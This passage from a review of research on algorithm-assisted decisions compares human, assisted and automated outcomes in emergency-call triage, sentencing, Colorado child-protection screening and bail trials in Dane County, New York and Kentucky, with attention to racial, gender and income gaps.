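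| | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Public, Black men | Public, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased warning | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased warning | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the figures for biased recommendations differ from 1 by more than chance could explain. Clinicians and members of the public treated men of different races and religions about equally without AI, but unequally when they received a biased model's recommendations on what to do. Clinical experience did little to reduce this effect.

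The evidence that wording mattered is stronger for religion than for race. Based on the published margins of error, biased recommendations and biased warnings had clearly different effects for Muslim men, among both clinicians and the public. For Black men, the difference could be due to chance.

Participants also followed the two kinds of advice to very different degrees. A recommendation from the biased model nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would call the police, while a warning from the same model had no detectable effect. Biased warnings caused no disparity largely because people did not act on them. Ignoring warnings protects groups from a bad model, but it could also prevent people from benefiting from a good one. Warnings from the unbiased model raised the odds that clinicians would call the police by 57%, but members of the public did not respond to them. Adam and colleagues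 suggest that clinicians may have discounted the biased model because it proposed calling the police too often.

This gives some support to showing people a prediction without a recommendation. Albright distinguished between the two in Kentucky's bail system. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute part of a recommendation's influence to fear of blame, but nobody could be blamed for a decision about a fictional caller, so a recommendation can evidently influence people without that fear.

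Adam and colleagues measured how evenly participants called the police across groups, but they did not measure whether each call was right or how accurate the model was on its own. Although automating the decisions would have put all of the model's bias into effect, the results do not show how much of that bias the clinicians removed. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants careful. If a name, accent or photograph had conveyed them instead, the unaided decisions might have shown a bias, and warnings would then have been less likely to leave people with fair decisions.

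Screen layout can change how people use advice. Groh and colleagues randomly varied the order of the three buttons that doctors used to respond to the model. When the option to adopt the model's suggestion as the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 12 points less accurate and primary-care doctors' were 7 points less accurate. The drop for dermatologists was larger than their average gain from the model. The researchers found no significant evidence that the order changed the gap between skin tones.

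### When risk information reverses a gap

Judges can also respond differently to the same information about people from different groups. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges to sentence a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either a construction labourer who had not finished high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included risk information, which was identical for both men, or did not.

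Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the researchers' estimates of the chance that a judge would send each man to jail or prison:

| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer man without the risk information and towards the richer man with it. The average chance of incarceration for the two men barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.8%, so anyone looking only at the overall incarceration rate would have concluded that the information had no effect.

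Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty affects a sentence in two opposite ways. It can make an offender seem less to blame, because hardship helps explain the crime, but it can also make the offender seem more likely to reoffend. Risk information may have shifted the judges' attention from blame to future crime, and led them to treat the same score as more serious for the poorer man. Green and Chen later found a related effect in their bail experiment, where seeing a score made participants give more weight to risk.

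The result does not fit a theory in which judges care only about accurate prediction. In Gillis and colleagues' model, a prediction that is the same for both groups leaves the gap between them unchanged. In this experiment, identical information changed the gap by about 30 points.

Skeem and colleagues did not evaluate a model on its own, and the defendants were invented, so there were no later records to check predictions against. Still, a rule based only on the risk information would have given both men the same sentence. In this case, automation would have produced no gap, while judges given the risk information showed a gap in the opposite direction from unaided judges.

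That comparison depends on the two men having the same score. Some real risk tools count education or neighbourhood disadvantage, so a labourer who left school early could receive a higher score than a technician with a degree. Automation would then produce a gap by itself, and judges who treat poverty as a further sign of risk would widen it.

The researchers chose a case in which probation and incarceration were both reasonable sentences, to give judges as much discretion as possible. They warn that the effect may be smaller for clearer cases, other offences or low-risk defendants. It may also be smaller in a real courtroom, where judges meet the defendant and have much more information.

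## A randomised trial in child protection screening

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) measured whether people are better off when professionals see a model's output, which test cases can't show because decisions about them affect no one. In a child protection agency in Colorado, staff deciding whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect could see a risk score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. The researchers then tracked the children's hospital visits.

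### The decision and the score

When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, the report usually goes to a team of about five social workers, who meet the next weekday morning. The team hears the allegation, looks up the family's history and talks until everyone agrees whether to send an investigator. During the trial, teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. The agency offered some of the other families voluntary help, and many of the rest never learned that anyone had reported them.

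An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong. Unlike a lower rate of money bail, a lower investigation rate is therefore not always an advantage for a group.

The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan built it from about 500,000 records of Colorado children reported between 2010 and 2014. It does not use race or ethnicity, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection agencies. Scores run from 1 to 20. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15, and 48% at 20.

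The score does not reflect the latest allegation. It can be low for a child with no history even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate, and high for a child with a long history even when the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The tool made no recommendation, and managers encouraged but did not require teams to consult it. Teams wrote down the score for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could see.

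### How the trial worked

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The software showed no score for families in the control group, so the trial compares assisted decisions with unaided ones made by the same workforce.

The randomisation had some faults. The software overwrote some assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. An attempted repair then moved 80 children from the control group to the score group and made large sets of siblings with no listed mother more likely to get a score. The analysis adjusts for the sibling problem, and the two groups had similar characteristics before the trial.

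The main outcome is a harm index based on hospital records from the whole state. It combines six counts for each child:

- emergency, urgent or trauma admissions
- admissions with an injury
- emergency visits that better care could have prevented
- visits related to drugs or alcohol
- visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment
- visits for assault or self-harm

Grimon and Mills put the six counts on a common scale, averaged them, and scaled the average so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. They left out the first 30 days after a report because an investigation can lead to medical visits. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the measure also covers children the agency did not visit.

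### Less harm from the same number of investigations

The harm index was 0.05 SD lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4.6% of the time. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 SD higher than those who did not.

Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05). The other five counts also fell, but not significantly. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index fell from 1.5% to 0.6% (p = 0.004), although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

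The evidence of a benefit is reasonable but not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills registered the six counts before the trial but not how they would combine them, and other ways of combining them give p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. But for about 11% of the children assigned to have a score, teams tried to see it and couldn't, and these children did no better than the control group, which suggests that the score itself caused the benefit.

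The Colorado teams achieved this without investigating more families. They investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at much the same rate, with or without the tool, although the US Administration for Children and Families promotes predictive tools as a way to divert low-risk families and flag high-risk ones. The agency has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to test such tools.

Seeing the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. The children they did not investigate later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than the uninvestigated children in the control group. Because assignment was random, the assisted teams must have left out safer children and investigated those in more danger. The difference in the harm index was significant only at the 10% level, but the injury findings are consistent with it. Investigators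 found injuries on 6% of the children they visited in the control group and on about 11% of those they visited after a team had seen the score.

### Gaps in harm

Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children each had a higher harm index than other children. Low-income children here are those whose families received food stamps. The estimates suggest that assistance reduced these gaps by more than half.

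| | Children in group | Gap without score (SD) | Change with score (SD) | Change in gap | p-value of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 0.18 | −0.15 | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −0.07 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Low-income | 2,977 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −55% | 0.17 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. For Black children, the 95% margin of error runs from a fall of almost 1 SD to a rise of about 0.5 SD, so the trial provides almost no evidence on whether their gap in harm shrank. For low-income children, it runs from a fall of 0.15 SD, which would more than close the gap, to a rise of about 0.03 SD.

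Grimon and Mills argue that the results are still informative. In their view, someone who initially thought any change between a 200% fall and a 200% rise was equally likely should now think it unlikely that the gaps widened for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children. This falls short of showing that the gaps narrowed. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the four gaps combined, but the researchers withdrew that result after tracing it to a software error.

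### Gaps in who gets investigated

Teams that did not see the risk score investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children, and differences in risk scores explained almost none of this gap. The gap was an estimated 13 points smaller among teams that saw the score, though this reduction could be due to chance. It was concentrated among children with below-median scores. The rates below are calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

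| | Black children | Other children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores, unaided | 69.3% | 26.7% | 42.6 |
| Lower scores, assisted | 32.4% | 30.0% | 2.4 |
| Higher scores, unaided | 42.7% | 31.5% | 11.2 |
| Higher scores, assisted | 41.4% | 30.5% | 10.9 |

The fall of about 40 points for lower-scoring children is statistically significant (p = 0.03 in a test suited to small samples), but there are reasons for caution. Grimon and Mills report only that each combination of race, score level and trial group contained at least 23 children. Siblings are usually investigated together, so a few families could change the rates considerably. Unaided teams also investigated lower-scoring Black children much more often than higher-scoring ones, which is odd and may reflect chance variation.

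The result also depends on the method. The preregistered analysis, which used the full 20-point scale instead of dividing children at the median, produced a smaller estimate that was not statistically significant. The estimate was also smaller and not significant when the researchers added hospital records of race to the agency's own records, which lacked race for 29% of children. The original gap for lower-scoring children is 60 points in the article's text, but the regression results imply about 43.

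If the effect is real, it doesn't fit the theory of Gillis and colleagues, in which an evaluator who sees a group-blind prediction keeps the same gap between groups. That evaluator has taken in everything on record, but a team with about 20 minutes per case may not have, and might rely on a stereotype. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led teams to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children. They found no sign that investigating fewer of these children led to more harm, but the sample was too small to rule out an increase.

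### Simulating automation

No family in the trial had its case decided by the score alone. Grimon and Mills instead used the control group to simulate what would have happened under automation:

1. Rank the children by risk score.
2. Investigate the 30% with the highest scores, which keeps the number of investigations the same.
3. Compare these choices with the ones that unaided teams made.
4. Where the choices agree, use the harm that the hospital records show.
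5. Where they differ, make an assumption about how the child would have fared.

The first two steps are enough to calculate each group's investigation rate, because every child in the control group had a score even though the teams couldn't see it. The simulated rule selected Hispanic and low-income children for investigation significantly more often than unaided teams did. Unaided teams showed no significant gap for either group after accounting for the score. For all four groups in the harm table, the estimated investigation gap was smaller with assisted teams than with the simulated rule, though some of these differences were imprecisely estimated.

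Estimating harm is more difficult. Consider 100 children in the control group, of whom the teams investigated 30. Because the teams' investigation rate barely varied with the score, they would have picked about 9 of the 30 highest scorers. An automated rule that selected those 30 highest scorers would stop about 21 of the teams' investigations and start about 21 others. The teams and the rule agree on the remaining 58 children, so their outcomes are known.

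For children whom only the teams investigated, Grimon and Mills assume that cancelling the visit would have done no damage. This favours automation. For children whom only the rule would investigate, they subtract an assumed benefit, *R*, from the harm that actually occurred:

harm under automation = the larger of (observed harm − *R*) and the lowest possible harm

If *R* is 0.5 SD, a child with an index of 0.8 would have had an index of 0.3. A child with no relevant hospital visits already has the minimum index, so an investigation can't lower it. About 59% of control children had no hospital visit of any kind, which limits the possible gain from investigating more high scorers under the rule.

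The researchers tried a range of values for *R*. Harm was lower with assisted teams than with the automated rule when *R* was below 1 SD, although the difference was within the margin of error, and about equal for larger values. Automation thus offered no clear gain in safety to offset its wider investigation gaps, even under generous assumptions. The method resembles the formal bounds Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for bail decisions.

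The simulation can't show whether automation would have prevented more harm than unaided teams. It assumes that automation does no harm when it cancels an investigation and does good when it adds one, so automation can never do worse than them.

Grimon and Mills also considered partial automation, in which the agency must investigate every child above a certain score, a policy that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams without access to the score had not investigated, average harm was almost 0.6 SD above the control group's mean. A compulsory visit might have helped some of them. When teams could see the score, average harm among the children they had not investigated was only 0.1 SD above that mean, because they had already found many of the children in danger. For these teams, a mandatory rule would require many extra investigations for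 a modest benefit.

### How much the simulation proves

The simulated rule is a weak version of automation. No agency could adopt it, because it ignores the allegation and so would lead the agency to skip some investigations that the law requires and open others without legal grounds. A system that applied the legal criteria first and used the score only where they left a choice would be more realistic and might perform better.

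The score predicts removal to foster care, not who would benefit from a visit. Many high-scoring families already had an open case, and in the previous year the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might achieve little. Officials decide on removals, so the scores may reproduce any past bias in those decisions.

A different model might therefore do better. As an upper limit, Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that ranked children by the harm they later suffered, which nobody could know in advance. This rule outperformed assisted teams if an investigation lowered harm by more than about 0.5 SD. The trial is evidence against letting this score make the decisions, but leaves open whether a model trained on the allegation and on the effects of past visits could outperform a team.

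The wider gaps in investigations under automation are also not necessarily unfair, because Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm on average, and a rule that found the children most at risk might well investigate more of them. Grimon and Mills reply that the extra investigations would not have reduced these children's harm more than assistance did, but this depends on the same assumptions about unseen outcomes as the rest of the simulation.

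The choice of outcome can reverse the comparison. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a very similar score in another large county in the western United States and found that a rule based on the score would have predicted removals to foster care better than the screening teams' decisions did. But the developers trained the model to predict removals, and teams have other aims. Grimon and Mills's hospital records are a more independent test, though they omit harm that never leads to a hospital visit.

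Evidence from the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also shows that the effects of assistance may not last. Because of a technical limit, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families, with no comparable effect for high-risk families, and its influence faded over time. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because the morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases.

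### Why the score may have helped

Grimon and Mills think the main reason is that the teams and the model had different information. The score summarised the past, and only the team knew about the latest allegation. Workers also knew what the score left out, which should have made it easier to judge when to depart from it. Combining this information can make assisted decisions better than those of either the person or the model alone, a case that Donahue and colleagues' theory leaves out. The trial's estimates suggest that this happened, although the advantage over the simulated rule is uncertain.

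The teams' notes give some support to this explanation. Notes mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of cases with the score, compared with 59% without it (p = 0.059). They included words about urgency, past events or new circumstances in 69% of cases with the score, compared with 65% without it (p = 0.039). The teams may have spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on asking what had changed. The differences are small and based on keywords the researchers chose, so they are only suggestive.

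Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases. In the 52% of cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", the harm index was about 0.10 SD lower with the score, while in the other cases there was no difference. The pattern was similar for discussions lasting at least 15 minutes, and for children who had recently been to hospital for a reason linked to maltreatment. An agency that automated the easy cases and left the difficult ones to assisted teams might therefore keep most of the benefit, but the trial did not test this arrangement.

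Group discussion may also have helped, since colleagues can question both a high score and someone's reasons for dismissing it. The estimated reductions in some harm gaps were greater in larger teams. However, the researchers did not assign team sizes at random, and the control group also made decisions in teams, so the trial can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the score.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps in decisions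 or outcomes. This suggests that a score can also help by leading supervisors to do more for high-scoring children, whereas the Colorado teams chose differently among children with similar scores.

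## A randomised trial of bail recommendations in Dane County, Wisconsin

Grimon and Mills had to make assumptions about how children would have fared if an automated rule had sent them an investigator. A trial of bail recommendations in Dane County, Wisconsin, led to a method that avoids such assumptions, though it gives a range instead of a single figure. The trial compared a judge's decisions with and without a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used its data to estimate what would have happened if the recommendations had been binding.

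### The assessment and the trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk tool for a defendant's first hearing, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. It uses nine factors, which cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its weights seem to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

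A separate formula combines the scores with other information, such as the type of charge, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. Defendants released on a signature bond promise to return to court and pay nothing. Those given cash bail must deposit money with the court before they can go home, and Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to provide the money.

The judge also had information that the PSA lacked. Each case included a police officer's sworn statement describing the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

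The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not see them in advance, so nobody could steer a case into either group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 12 months, keeping only each person's first case. This left 1,891 cases, of which 40% involved white men, 39% non-white men, 13% white women and 8% non-white women.

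### How often the judge agreed

The PSA's recommendation is on record for every case, even when the judge never saw it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare it with the judge's decisions in both groups.

| | Not shown to the judge (943 cases) | Shown to the judge (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
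| PSA chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, a statistically significant increase. Agreement rose most for white defendants and for men. But the judge still overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, usually to be more lenient. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of all cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%.

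The judge's overall cash bail rate barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because two changes offset each other. Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the share receiving it rose from 43% to 52%. Among other defendants, it fell from 15% to 11%. As in Colorado, assistance seems to have changed who received the harsher decision but not how many people did.

### Comparing three arrangements when only two took place

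In this trial, a false positive is needless cash bail, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble. Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can't tell how anyone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is true even of defendants who paid and went home, because the money at stake may have changed their behaviour.

The invented figures below illustrate what researchers can still work out. In this example, researchers randomly assign 100 defendants to an unaided judge and 100 to an assisted judge, then record whether each defendant is arrested for a new crime.

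| PSA recommends | Judge chooses | Unaided judge | Assisted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54 (12 arrested, 42 not) | 57 (13 arrested, 44 not) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 10 (unknown) | 7 (unknown) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20 (8 arrested, 12 not) | 17 (6 arrested, 11 not) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 16 (unknown) | 19 (unknown) |

The unaided judge made 20 false negatives and the assisted judge made 19. Nobody can count the false positives because they are among the unknown cases, but random assignment gave both judges about the same number of harmless defendants. The unaided judge gave signature bonds to 54 of them and the assisted judge to 55, so the assisted judge made an estimated one fewer false positive, subject to chance variation.

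Automation is harder to compare with the unaided judge. They make the same decision in 70 of the 100 cases, so only the other 30 matter. The PSA would impose cash bail on 20 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds, and their behaviour is on record. It would catch 8 people whom the judge missed and burden 12 harmless ones. It would also give signature bonds to 10 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Let *u* be the number of those 10 who would have offended. Compared with the unaided judge, automation would then produce

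- 12 − (10 − *u*), or 2 + *u*, additional false positives
- *u* − 8 additional false negatives

If *u* is 0, automation makes 6 fewer errors in total, and if *u* is 10, it makes 14 more. False positives increase in either case.

The assisted judge's cases narrow this range. Each judge had 64 defendants for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and random assignment makes the two sets alike. Among the assisted judge's 64, at least 13 would offend and at least 44 would not, so the number of offenders is between 13 and 20. The unaided judge's 64 should contain the same number. Of those offenders, 12 were among the people the unaided judge gave signature bonds, so *u* must be between 1 and 8. Automation therefore adds between 3 and 10 false positives, and its effect on the total number of errors ranges from 4 fewer to 10 more.

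Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that such bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. The bounds widen as the judge more often imposes cash bail against the PSA's recommendation. The calculation requires only a decision for each case, so it also works for a model that was not used in the trial.

### Errors with assistance and under automation

Assistance made little difference to the judge's errors. In the original data, 22.4% of all defendants in the unaided group received a signature bond and then committed a new crime, compared with 21.3% in the assisted group. Another 52.4% of the unaided group and 53.1% of the assisted group received a signature bond and did not commit a new crime, so assistance reduced false positives by about 0.7 points. Both changes are well within a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

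Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors. The result held overall and separately for white defendants, non-white defendants, men and women. An earlier draft reported the same for missed court dates and violent crime.

Automation would have led to significantly more false positives than the unaided judge overall, among non-white defendants, and among men. It would also have made significantly more total errors for non-white defendants. For white defendants and women, the increase in false positives for new crime was not statistically significant. False negatives did not clearly differ in any group. Comparing automation with the assisted judge gave similar results.

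The agreement table helps explain why the false positives stand out despite the missing outcomes. In the unaided group, the PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released on signature bonds, and signature bonds for 89 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Automation could have avoided at most 89 of the judge's false positives, and it would have added more than 89 new ones unless at least 106 of the 195 (54%) went on to offend. Only 30% of all the people whom the unaided judge released on signature bonds went on to offend.

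Whether automation is worse overall depends on how much each error matters. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as failing to prevent a new crime, the unaided judge does better. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and automation was not clearly better at any of them. For violent crime, the unaided judge does better even if needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as failing to prevent a violent crime. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so nearly all cash bail counts as needless by that measure.

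### Whether automation would have widened the racial gap

Ben-Michael and colleagues did not test whether automation would have widened the gap between white and non-white defendants. They report a separate range for each group, with its margin of error. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other without the two effects differing significantly from each other.

More data would not necessarily settle the question, because the missing outcomes leave a range of possible effects for each group. Suppose automation adds between 3 and 10 false positives per hundred non-white defendants and between 0 and 8 per hundred white defendants. The change in the difference between the groups could then be anything from a 5-point decrease to a 10-point increase.

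The researchers' measure also differs from the false positive rate because it divides false positives by all the defendants in a group, not just the harmless ones. Suppose 60% of one group and 80% of another are harmless, and a court imposes cash bail on 20% of the harmless people in each. The false positive rate is 20% for both groups, but the researchers' measure is 12% for the first and 16% for the second. Their measure is suitable for comparing two arrangements within one group, since the share of harmless people stays the same. Comparing the two groups' figures would mix differences in error rates with differences in behaviour.

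If the recommendations had been binding, non-white defendants would probably have faced more needless cash bail than they did with a judge deciding. The trial does not establish that their disadvantage relative to white defendants would have grown.

### Assistance and the gap between men and women

The effect of assistance on gaps is easier to study, because both groups of cases have real decisions. The counts published by Imai and colleagues give these rates of cash bail:

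| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white women | 21.0% | 8.2% |
| White women | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Gap between men and women (points) | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| Gap between non-white and white defendants (points) | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The gap between men and women more than doubled and the racial gap shrank by about two-thirds, but chance could explain either change. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the change in the gender gap and 8 for the change in the racial gap. The fall in cash bail among non-white women is the most striking, but it is based on only 17 of 81 cases without the PSA and 6 of 73 with it. The researchers considered these groups too small to analyse white and non-white women separately.

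A selection-rate gap can also reflect differences in behaviour, so Imai and colleagues compared defendants who posed the same kind of risk. They divided people into four types:

- safe: would stay out of trouble even on a signature bond
- easily preventable: a small cash bail would be enough to keep them out of trouble
- preventable: only cash bail above $1,000 would do so
- risky: would get into trouble whatever the judge decided

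Under this definition, decisions are fair if people of the same type have the same chance of cash bail regardless of group. It resembles Arnold and colleagues' unwarranted disparity, but it also accounts for whether bail would change what a person does.

Even without the PSA, the judge appeared more likely to impose cash bail on men than on women of the same type. Showing the judge the PSA seems to have widened this gap. For violent crime, the increase was statistically significant among every type except safe defendants. For race, the researchers compared only white and non-white men and found no significant effect.

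The gender result is weaker than its statistical significance suggests. Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because that would mean knowing how the same person behaves under each decision. Imai and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model, assuming that the available records include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. Unrecorded statements by lawyers at the hearing could violate this assumption. When the researchers allowed for moderate violations, the results were broadly similar, but the estimates for women became much less certain. Only 109 defendants, men and women combined, were arrested for a violent crime.

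If the effect is real, giving the judge the PSA widened the gender gap even though gender had been removed from it. The judge became more lenient towards women of every type, but harsher mainly towards men at risk of committing violent crime. The PSA may therefore have helped the judge distinguish more dangerous men from safer ones without doing the same for women.

### A harsh rule or a poor prediction

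The comparison with automation tests the PSA's recommendations as the county issued them, not the best use of its scores. A rule that imposes cash bail on 36% of defendants will usually produce more false positives than a judge who imposes it on 25%. If 70 of every 100 defendants are harmless and both choose people at random, the rule would impose cash bail on about 25 harmless people and the judge on about 18. Raising the score needed for a cash bail recommendation would make automation more lenient without changing any prediction.

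The results are therefore stronger evidence against making these recommendations binding than against automation in general. Imai and colleagues similarly estimated that a signature bond was the best choice for most defendants, even among those for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, unless preventing misconduct mattered much more than avoiding unnecessary bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a form of partial automation that would make fewer errors than the judge alone. The best rule they found follows the recommendation only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime. It reduced total errors even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes, but by only 0.4 percentage points. Showing the judge the recommendation only in similar cases reduced errors by one percentage point compared with never showing it. Both figures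 come from the cases used to choose the rules, so they may overstate the benefit in new cases.

The researchers used the same method to test Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions would have caused more false positives than the unaided judge's, overall and in all four groups. The instructions told it to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining the term, so this result also depends on how strict the model was. The result isn't evidence about current models, but researchers could test one on the same records without running another trial.

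### Interim data on cash bail

All these results come from interim data, which cover around 40% of the cases in the trial and 12 months of a planned two-year follow-up. Shin says in *Replication Codes for Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the research team uses the data "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". Later corrections reduced the share of defendants recorded as missing court from 29% to 18%. Imai and colleagues' estimates for that outcome use the earlier figures, so they might change.

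The trial took place in one county, and the researchers often refer to "the judge" in the singular, so the results may reflect the habits of very few people. A judge who trusted the PSA more, or who had a stronger bias, could have produced different gaps. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, so seeing it in half the cases might have influenced decisions in the others. That would make assistance look less effective than it was. Imai and colleagues looked for this influence and found no sign of it.

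The trial also measures cash bail, not detention, so equal rates of cash bail for two groups would not mean that equal shares of them stayed in jail. The researchers left out the other conditions a judge could order, which were monitoring, drug tests and a ban on contacting someone. The PSA could have changed how often each group faced these conditions without affecting any of the figures above.

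## Court records: what judges' overrides did to racial gaps

Trials like the one in Dane County are rare, but courts keep records of their bail decisions, and some assign cases to judges roughly at random. Researchers have used these records to simulate binding rules and to study how judges responded to scores and recommendations they were free to ignore.

### The case for letting a model decide bail

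*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known simulation, trained a model on past New York City cases and estimated what would have happened if the model had replaced the judges. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while detaining the same number of people, or detained up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider when setting bail.

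The simulation assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges had good reasons for detention that were not in the records, this assumption would make the model look better than it is.

The researchers therefore added a check that didn't need the assumption. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and used the model to choose which of them to detain until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The defendants who remained released committed less crime than those the stricter judges had released. This comparison is fair if lenient and strict judges receive similar cases, which near-random assignment makes likely.

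Requiring the model to release the same share of each racial group made the reduction in crime only slightly smaller, and crime still fell by about 23%. But a model has to use defendants' race to guarantee equal release rates.

Without a constraint, a model can produce a large racial gap, as Arnold and colleagues' group-blind model for New York did. About three-quarters of that gap was unwarranted. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that about two-thirds of the racial gap in the city judges' release rates was unwarranted. They found evidence that judges were racially biased and also used race as a guide to risk.

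### Kentucky's recommendation

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature began recommending release without money bail for defendants with scores below 14, but judges kept the final decision. Albright compared these lower-scoring defendants with higher-scoring ones before and after the change. Among the lower-scoring defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half.

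This comparison assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. They had done so beforehand, but only about three months of earlier data are usable because Kentucky changed how it calculated the score in March.

Albright also compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Besides the recommendation, the two groups differed in their risk label, which judges heard as "moderate risk" below the cut-off and "high risk" above it, and defendants above it more often had a felony conviction. These differences existed before the recommendation was introduced, when lenient bail was already 6.5 percentage points more common just below the cut-off. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. Assuming the other differences had stayed the same, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 6.2 points, compared with a rate of 16% just above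 the cut-off.

The 2011 law also required judges to consider the risk levels. Before the law, they seem to have done so in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions near the cut-off by 30% to 40%. An earlier draft of the paper put the increase at about 50%.

The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by about half as much, 9.4 points, for Black defendants. Before the law, the rates were nearly the same, at 31% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants. Afterwards, among defendants with scores below 14, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than Black defendants. Albright also found a gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

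Judges' overrides almost tripled the racial gap across all defendants, to 9.3 points from the 3.3 points it would have been if the recommendation had been binding.

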